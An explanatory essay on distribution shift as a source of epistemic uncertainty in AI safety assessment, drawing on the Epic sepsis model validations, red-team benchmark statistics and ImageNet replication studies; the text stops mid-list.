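# Data distribution shift as a source of epistemic uncertainty in AI safety assessment

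## Why a test result may not carry over: distribution shift, risk and epistemic uncertainty

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a machine-learning system and the data the system receives in use. A program that reads X-rays well in the hospital that supplied its training images may read them badly in another hospital with different scanners and patients. The problem has a large technical literature, much of it about building systems that cope better with such shifts.

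A safety assessor runs a system on one set of inputs, counts the failures and draws a conclusion about the inputs the system will receive in everyday use, most of which do not exist yet. If the two sets differ, the failure rate in use can be far from the measured rate. The usual margin of error does not account for this, because it covers only random variation in which inputs were sampled for the test. Often nobody knows how the two sets differ, or by how much. Decision theorists call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could in principle be removed with more information.

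### Three distributions and the gaps between them

A distribution describes how often each kind of input, with its correct or safe output, occurs in a setting. A system learns from the training distribution, an assessor measures it on the test distribution, and in use it receives inputs from the deployment distribution. Distribution shift (also called dataset shift in older sources) is any difference between two of these. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) express this as a joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct outputs Y that differs between the two settings.

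A system can fail when deployment data differ from its training data, and a test can miss that failure if the test data differ from deployment data too. Developers often randomly hold out part of the training data as a test set, so the test data resemble the training data but are no closer to deployment data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split can preserve the same artefact in both sets. For example, if one hospital's scanner leaves a mark on every image of a sick patient, a program can pass the test by detecting the mark rather than the disease.

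Different kinds of distribution shift call for different remedies. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right output for each input stays the same. For example, a developer might test a skin cancer detection program on sharp photographs from a clinic, then put it in a phone app where half the pictures are blurred. The mix of pictures has changed, but the right diagnosis for any given picture has not.

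In a label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, flu has the same symptoms in July and January, but more people have it in January. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of patients without flu. If 5% of all patients have flu, about 30% of those with a fever have flu. If 30% of all patients have flu, that share rises to about 77%. An alarm that goes off for every fever is therefore correct far more often in winter, although neither the alarm nor the illness has changed.

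Concept shift (or concept drift) means that the right output for the same input changes. For example, if a legislature raises a tax allowance in April, the answer that a chatbot gave correctly in March becomes wrong, even though the question is the same.

### What a sample estimates

The quantity that an assessor wants has a standard formula. Let h be the system and L a loss function, which puts a number on how bad the output h(x) is when the right output is y. For plain error counting, L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of h on a distribution P is the expected loss:

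R(h, P) = Σ P(x, y) × L(h(x), y)

The sum runs over every pair of input and right output (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). Nobody can compute it directly, since nobody has P. What the assessor has is m cases from P, and the average loss on them, the empirical risk:

R̂(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

By the law of large numbers, R̂(h) converges to R(h, P) as m grows, provided that the cases are independent draws from P. If the deployment distribution is D, the average still converges to R(h, P), and testing on more cases from P does not change the difference between R(h, P) and R(h, D). The two risks may happen to be equal, for instance if the system errs equally often on every kind of case, but the law of large numbers does not guarantee this.

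A hypothetical example shows how far the error rate in use can be from the test result. A system errs on 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. The test has 10,000 cases, of which 10% are hard. The system makes 90 errors on the 9,000 easy cases and 200 on the 1,000 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 2.9%, with a 95% margin of about 0.3 percentage points either way. In use, half the cases are hard, so the error rate rises to 10.5%.

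| Setting | Share of hard cases | Error on easy cases | Error on hard cases | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Use, with a new mix | 50% | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Use, with a new mix and more errors on hard cases | 50% | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |

The 10.5% in the middle row differs from the test result by more than twenty times the margin of error. The assessor's arithmetic was correct, and the system has not become worse at anything since the test.

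### Safety as low risk and low epistemic uncertainty

The philosopher Niklas Möller argued in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that treating safety as the opposite of risk leaves out deficiencies in knowledge, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate and some estimates are based on very little knowledge. In his thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), he applied the argument to engineering practice, where several standard principles make little sense if their only purpose is to lower a calculated risk.

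In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts put the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still fit them, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result is a disaster. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 safety principles into four groups, with the distinction between risk and uncertainty as the key.

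Kush Varshney brought this idea into machine learning with *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so a dull story at the top of a news page does not count. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, for lack of information that someone could in principle gather. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes the double aim as reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms".

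Whether a mismatch between test and deployment counts as risk or epistemic uncertainty depends on what people know about it. If the assessor knows that half the cases in use will be hard, the 10.5% error rate follows by arithmetic, and the mismatch is a risk like any other. If nobody knows the share of hard cases, the error rate could be anything from 1% to 20%, and the assessor can't use the 10,000 test results to assign probabilities to the values in between. This uncertainty is epistemic because someone could find out the share by sampling the inputs after release. Sampling error also reflects a lack of knowledge, but assessors can calculate its size using probability theory and so include it in test reports.

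Varshney points out that learning by minimising the average loss assumes that the training examples come from the true distribution, and they may not. It may also be impossible to find out which distribution they do come from, in which case the standard corrections for covariate shift can't be applied. The same problems affect test data. (Varshney and others at IBM later put questions about shift into FactSheets, a template for suppliers' declarations.) Varshney also thought that the problem is worst in high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, which tend to have unrepresentative data and few predictions, while a web portal choosing news stories can test on millions of clicks. Chatbots don't fit this division well, because they operate at the scale of a web portal but some of their conversations carry stakes as high as those of medical diagnosis.

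Not everyone accepts the distinction between risk and uncertainty. In the tradition founded by Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a rational person can assign a probability to anything, including an unknown mix of cases. On this view, ignorance about the share of hard cases is a probability distribution over the possible shares, which makes the uncertainty an ordinary risk. For example, if every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected error rate is 10.5%.

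That is also the figure for a deployment in which half the cases are known to be hard, but the range of possible error counts is very different. Over 10,000 uses, the known mix produces about 1,050 errors, give or take 60. With the unknown mix, the count could be anywhere from about 100 to about 2,000. Followers of Ramsey and Savage can fairly reply that the assessor should report the whole spread and not just its average. But the spread comes from the assessor's judgment rather than the test, and more testing of the same kind will not narrow it.

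Varshney acknowledges in one sentence that some decision theorists raise this objection, but follows Möller in keeping the distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty. A reason can be found elsewhere in the paper, which says that harmful outcomes often occur in conditions that are rare, unexpected or underdetermined, where the probabilities needed to calculate an expectation are unknown. Hansson argues more bluntly that, strictly speaking, only idealised dice, coins and roulette wheels have known probabilities, and that in all other cases people have chosen to simplify. Even when long experience gives a good estimate of a failure rate, that rate may not apply in a new context, which is the problem of distribution shift.

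The philosophical dispute is open, but it matters less than it seems to for someone reading a test report, because neither side can defend "2.9%, give or take 0.3" as a statement about deployment. One side would add a probability distribution over possible mixes and the other would state the ignorance separately, but both additions require someone to write down what the test left out.

### Reweighting, and where it stops working

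If the assessor does know the new mix, a correction exists. Write T for the test distribution and D for deployment. Multiplying and dividing by T(x, y) turns the deployment risk into an average over test cases:

R(h, D) = Σ T(x, y) × [D(x, y) / T(x, y)] × L(h(x), y)

Each test case is weighted by the ratio in square brackets, which is how common that kind of case is in deployment relative to the test. As Liu and colleagues note, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the risk in deployment. Under a covariate shift, the ratio simplifies to D(x) / T(x). The assessor then needs only a sample of deployment inputs, without the right answers, and inputs are usually easy to collect.

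In the example, easy cases make up 90% of the test and 50% of use, so each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. Each hard case gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The 90 errors on easy cases now count as 50 and the 200 on hard cases as 1,000, which makes 1,050 errors in 10,000 cases, or 10.5%. The corrected estimate is less precise. Hard cases now carry half the weight, but the test has only 1,000 of them, so the margin of error grows from 0.3 percentage points to about 1.2.

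The margin of error grows quickly as the number of hard cases in the test falls. If the test had contained only 10, they would still have received half the weight in the estimate, and the margin would have been about 12 points. With none, the weight could not be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. Reweighting therefore needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input met in deployment must also occur in the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) states this condition as an upper limit on the ratio D(x) / T(x) over all inputs. Suppose that 5% of the cases in deployment belong to a third kind, absent from the test, and the rest divide evenly into easy and hard. The error rate on the new kind could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 10% and 15%, and no analysis of the existing test results can narrow that range.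 If the new kind is also the dangerous kind, most of the harm may come from cases the test did not cover.

Medicine and lending also have the problem of missing outcomes, which Ulichney and Coston call selective labels. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and a hospital often learns whether a patient had a disease only if a doctor ordered the test. The cases with known outcomes are therefore a biased sample even of the old distribution. Ulichney and Coston's estimator adds a second weight to each of these cases, the inverse of the probability that a case like it has a recorded outcome. On hospital records from the eICU database, the estimator tracked the true error more closely than methods that correct only for distribution shift or only for selective labels.

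All of this assumes that the system errs as often on each kind of case as it did in the test. Suppose the error rate on hard cases rises to 40%, as in the last row of the table. The true overall rate is then 20.5%, but reweighting still gives 10.5% because it uses the error rates from the test. The rise could come from a concept shift, if the right outputs for hard cases have changed. It could also come from an unrecorded covariate shift, since "hard" is a coarse label and the hard cases in use may be more difficult than those in the test. The two look the same to the assessor. Ulichney and Coston say in a footnote that the covariate-shift assumption is not directly testable from the observable data, and there are proofs that no method can measure every shift from unlabelled inputs.

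In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. They use test data to certify that the answers reach a target precision, by default 90% correct. In one experiment, they created a label shift by raising the share of requests that fit none of the system's categories to 30%. Precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of the requests.

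In the next test, the inputs stayed the same but the correct outputs changed. Because the weights depend on the inputs, they held no information that could correct for this shift. At a 5% shift, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

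An assessor who does not know the new mix of cases can still choose a range of possible mixes and plan for the worst of them, an approach Varshney compares to safety margins in mechanical engineering. If hard cases will make up between 10% and 50% of use, the error rate to plan for is 10.5%. This upper bound holds as long as the range is right and the error rate on hard cases stays at 20%, but the test did not check either assumption.

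### Tests with no failures

Safety tests often find no failures, but that result only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases with no failures, one can put the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 cases with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of just under 1%.

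Drug safety specialists have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two considerations that the formula leaves out: how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they followed for how long.

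Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. The paper separates two conditions that are easy to run together. Statistical sufficiency means that the sample is large enough. Distributional validity means that the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment. (There is also a condition of structural generalisation, which asks that a pass reflect more than familiarity with the test's own phrasings.)

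Kaur judges the sample sizes of existing tests fairly favourably. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection, the test supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the model's rate of compliance. A model with a true rate of 1% would refuse all 520 only about one time in 200, but one with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time, so the test is too small for rarer harms. These figures also assume that the prompts are independent, and many are variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

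More prompts can fix all of that, but they don't improve distributional validity. Kaur argues this by supposing that a model fails on every input of one kind and on nothing else, and that this kind is extremely rare in the test but nearly universal in deployment. The test finds no failures, yet the model fails almost every time in deployment. So unless something links the two distributions, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. The 0.57% bound applies only to requests like those in AdvBench.

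To see how much those requests differ from real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public archive of chatbot conversations. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The archive consists of ordinary use, which limits what the comparison shows, because the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Their prompts could differ greatly from typical queries and still resemble real attacks. As far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

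Mukundan and colleagues argue more generally that if two accounts of the world agree on everything one can observe, more observations of the same kind will not decide between them. They have in mind hidden explanations, such as whether a job applicant is diligent, but the point also applies to deployment. Every result the test could produce is compatible both with a future in which 10% of cases are hard and with one in which 50% are. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that the users, environments and conditions belong in the claim itself rather than in a later qualification. The claim "2.9% errors" is incomplete without them.

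If the test of easy and hard cases were a hundred times larger, with a million cases and 10% of them hard, the result would still be 2.9%, and the margin of error would shrink from 0.3 points to 0.03. If the true rate in use is 20.5%, the larger test gives a more precise wrong answer, and probably a more persuasive one. A random sample of 500 cases from actual use, checked for the right answers, would have a much wider margin of about 3.5 points, but the interval would be around 20.5%. Before release, however, there is no actual use to sample from.

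## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Its developer tested it on data from a few health systems, and other researchers have since tested it on patients elsewhere, so its actual performance can be compared with what hospitals expected.

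### What hospitals knew about the model

Epic Systems, which developed the sepsis model, sells electronic health record software. Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021 that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used that software and that hundreds of hospitals had the sepsis model. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

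The first version is a logistic regression. It gives each item in a patient's record a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The items include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the university's committee on clinical AI, explains the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and sends an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, which was 6 at Michigan.

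Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every such pair correctly gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the alert threshold, and it stays the same if sepsis becomes more common, provided that the patients with and without sepsis are otherwise the same kinds of patients as before.

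There was also a little published evidence. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) identified sepsis from billing codes and measured an AUC of 0.73 over 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The score typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis.

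### The Michigan validation

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a much larger test. It was an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or time that did not supply its training data. Michigan was not one of Epic's three training sites. The researchers compared the scores of adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019 with whether each patient had developed sepsis. They identified sepsis cases from the records using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria.

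The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays (7%). The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), yet it set off alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would still have had to evaluate eight people to find one case.

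Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

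The researchers had reported the same 183 patients as a weakness. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, and they made up 7% of all sepsis cases. Flagging them can reasonably be seen as a benefit, since earlier treatment can save lives, but the model set off alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients.

### Why the two figures differ

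Epic's point about the threshold applies to the missed cases and the false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, a trade-off that Epic's statement acknowledged. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

The definition of sepsis is a better explanation. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong given those choices, but objected that a model developed this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, when they recognise it, and clinicians miss some cases.

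Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, kept one definition of sepsis throughout, and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
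| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The drop from the first row to the second is 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's figure and the 2021 result. Distribution shift cannot have caused this drop, because the hospital and patients are the same in both rows. The last row is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so a high score often resulted from a doctor's existing suspicion. None of the three rows exactly reproduces Epic's method, so the experiment shows that timing has a large enough effect to explain the gap, but it does not prove that timing is the cause.

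Apart from the timing problem, the model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the model on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 research definition, and 0.94 under a definition derived from Medicare's quality measure. Changing the definition is formally a concept shift, even though the patients and their care remain the same.

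Isolating the effect of differences between hospitals requires holding the definition and the timing fixed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did this for version 1 while evaluating its successor in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Using Sepsis-3 at four health systems, they found that version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, suggests one reason. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

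Shift between hospitals is large enough to account for most of the gap at Michigan, but it probably wasn't the main cause there, since the model scored 0.87 on Michigan's own patients under the most generous rule. To settle this, someone would need to score Epic's original data by Michigan's rules.

The same difficulty affects a validation from Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, version 1 caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The authors suspect that the patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and on lower incomes, differed from those in Epic's training data. They may well be right, but they did not report the alarm's accuracy by race, and they defined sepsis differently from Epic. When they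 extended the window to the whole hospital stay, the share of cases caught rose to about 41% for the same patients and alerts.

### The alerts that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to dataset shift. It argues that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many patients now had a fever caused by a virus.

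*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) checked whether the nurses' reports matched the number of alerts. It counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

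The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but these numbers do not show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have made a rate of 14%, with no change in the model or in anyone's health. The other 410 alerts a day have at least two possible explanations. The new patients may have been sicker, in which case many of the extra alerts could have been correct. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with Covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Or the model may have misclassified signs of Covid-19 as signs of bacterial sepsis.

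Telling these apart would require knowing which flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, and the alert study did not measure accuracy. If sepsis became more common, the alerts could have been right more often, as with the fever alarm in flu season. Finlayson and colleagues call Michigan's alerts spurious, but their letter gives no accuracy figures for the period. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without Covid-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is some evidence against a collapse in accuracy, though the risk associated with a score of 6 can change even when the model ranks patients equally well.

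Michigan had good reason to pause the alerts either way, because its nurses could respond to only a limited number and hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. But a hospital that monitors only the number of alerts can detect a change without learning whether the model is now wrong.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes. A hospital can also retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1.

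The 2026 validation covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. All four had retrained the model on local data. Each site could choose its own threshold, so the researchers compared them using the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
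| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. It also depended much less on clinicians having already noticed sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In Massachusetts, however, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

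False alarms remain common. Even at the best site, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis, depending on the hospital.

The last row of the table reflects the exclusion of some early sepsis cases. Version 2's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Epic advises ignoring them, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alarm that detects 60% of the rest detects about 42% of the total. The equivalent figure at Emory is 54%, so some of the difference between hospitals comes from how quickly each one completes blood counts.

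The margin of error at each site was only about 0.01, but the sites differed by 0.10, so a precise result at one doesn't allow a precise prediction for another. If the four were a random sample of health systems and their AUCs followed a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. That range is only a rough guide for hospitals outside the study, because the four weren't a random sample. All of them had retrained the model and had researchers who could study it.

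A hospital can narrow this range a little by looking at its own patients. The model did worse at the two sites that were each a single large referral centre, where patients were sicker and more of them developed sepsis after admission. The pattern was similar within the Massachusetts hospital group, where the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital planning to use the alarm mainly in intensive care should therefore expect less than the headline figure.

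A hospital can't adopt another hospital's threshold. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally, and note that many install such tools without doing so. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) call external validation the minimum for clinical credibility and add that success at one outside site does not guarantee success at another.

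The safest way to validate the model locally is to run it silently, calculating scores without showing them to staff. Otherwise, its alerts can affect the outcomes used to test it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched to version 2.

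Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem by running version 2 silently at three hospitals around Boston. They used it without local retraining, a case the four-system study could not assess. The AUC was 0.86 when they took the highest score for each patient, well within the range of the retrained versions. But a nurse receives alerts one at a time, and when they evaluated each prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital therefore needs to know how a published figure was calculated before comparing its own result with that figure.

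### Counting shift in patients

A change in AUC is hard to translate into consequences for patients. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) did this for shift over time in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using intensive care records from one Boston hospital. They trained their own neural networks, so their results are not about Epic's model. They trained a network on patients from 2008 to 2010, then used it to predict sepsis in patients from the same years and in patients from 2017 to 2019.

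Out of every 100 patients admitted to intensive care, about 11 develop sepsis. Judging by its results on patients from the period it was trained on, the network would miss 4 of the 11 and raise false alarms for 25 of the other 89. On later patients, it missed 5 and raised 32 false alarms. The shift therefore added about one missed case and seven false alarms per 100 admissions, or roughly 90 missed cases and 700 false alarms in a unit that admits 10,000 patients over several years.

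Sepsis predictions deteriorated most, while predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator held up better. Retraining on data from 2008 to 2016 reduced the missed cases to 3 and the false alarms to 29. Guo and colleagues also tried several algorithms designed to withstand shift, some of which could use the records, but not the outcomes, of up to 1,500 recent patients. The algorithms did no better overall than ordinary training on the same years.

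## Image classifiers retested on new pictures

Hospitals differ in their patients, definitions and timing all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in accuracy comes from distribution shift. Researchers who work with photographs have more control. They can collect a second set of test pictures by the same procedure as the first, run the same classifiers on both and look for the cause of any difference in accuracy. Many of the standard methods for measuring shift come from experiments on image classifiers published between 2018 and 2022.

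### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Its creators gathered candidate photographs from sources such as Flickr, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out those showing a given object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this procedure. They took Flickr photographs from a similar period, gave the workers closely matching instructions and selected 10,000 new pictures, ten for each category.

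They then ran dozens of existing classifiers on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
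| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

So the original test ranked the classifiers well, but it was a poor guide to their error rates on new pictures. A safety assessor needs those error rates, whereas a buyer choosing between two products needs only the ranking.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall. Chance could not account for it, because 10,000 pictures give a margin of error of at most about one point. Overfitting to the test was more plausible, because researchers had tuned their programs against the same test pictures for years and may have fitted quirks of those pictures. If overfitting were the cause, the later programs should have lost the most, because they had more tuning behind them. They lost slightly less, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This doesn't rule out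 a form of overfitting that makes every program lose the same amount.

The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of pictures. Recht and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new pictures. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for the classifiers, and on average they did no worse on the new pictures than on the old ones. Retuning one classifier's settings recovered only half a percentage point.

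Accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures depended heavily on how they were chosen. Recht and colleagues recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as showing the object, and built three correctly labelled test sets from the same candidates. On the set with the most frequently selected pictures, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On a set with a minimum frequency of 70%, it was 3.2 points lower. On the main set, which they had matched to ImageNet's own selection frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower.

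This was puzzling, because the matched pictures should have been about as easy as the originals. Their average selection frequency was 73%, against 71% for ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in that measurement. They compare it to flipping coins. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups will have the same record. But the fair coins will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

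Each selection frequency also came from only about ten workers. Unsorted Flickr pictures tend to be less clear than ImageNet's, so a high selection frequency for a Flickr picture was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to 40 workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained.

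The correction explains the fall in accuracy, but the classifiers still make the extra mistakes on the new pictures. Liu and colleagues class differences between a dataset and its re-collected version as covariate shift, which fits a change in how recognisable the objects are. Recht and colleagues knew that this property affected accuracy, tried to hold it constant and checked that they had succeeded, yet they still produced a harder test without realising it. An assessor who compares a test set with next year's inputs will usually know much less than they did about how either came about.

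### Detecting a shift without labels

After release, inputs are usually plentiful but right answers are scarce. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect a shift from the inputs alone. One approach is a two-sample test, which asks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution:

1. Take a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones.
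2. Reduce each input to a few numbers, since statistical tests work badly on thousands of pixels. A convenient choice is the output of the classifier under assessment, such as its probabilities for ten categories.
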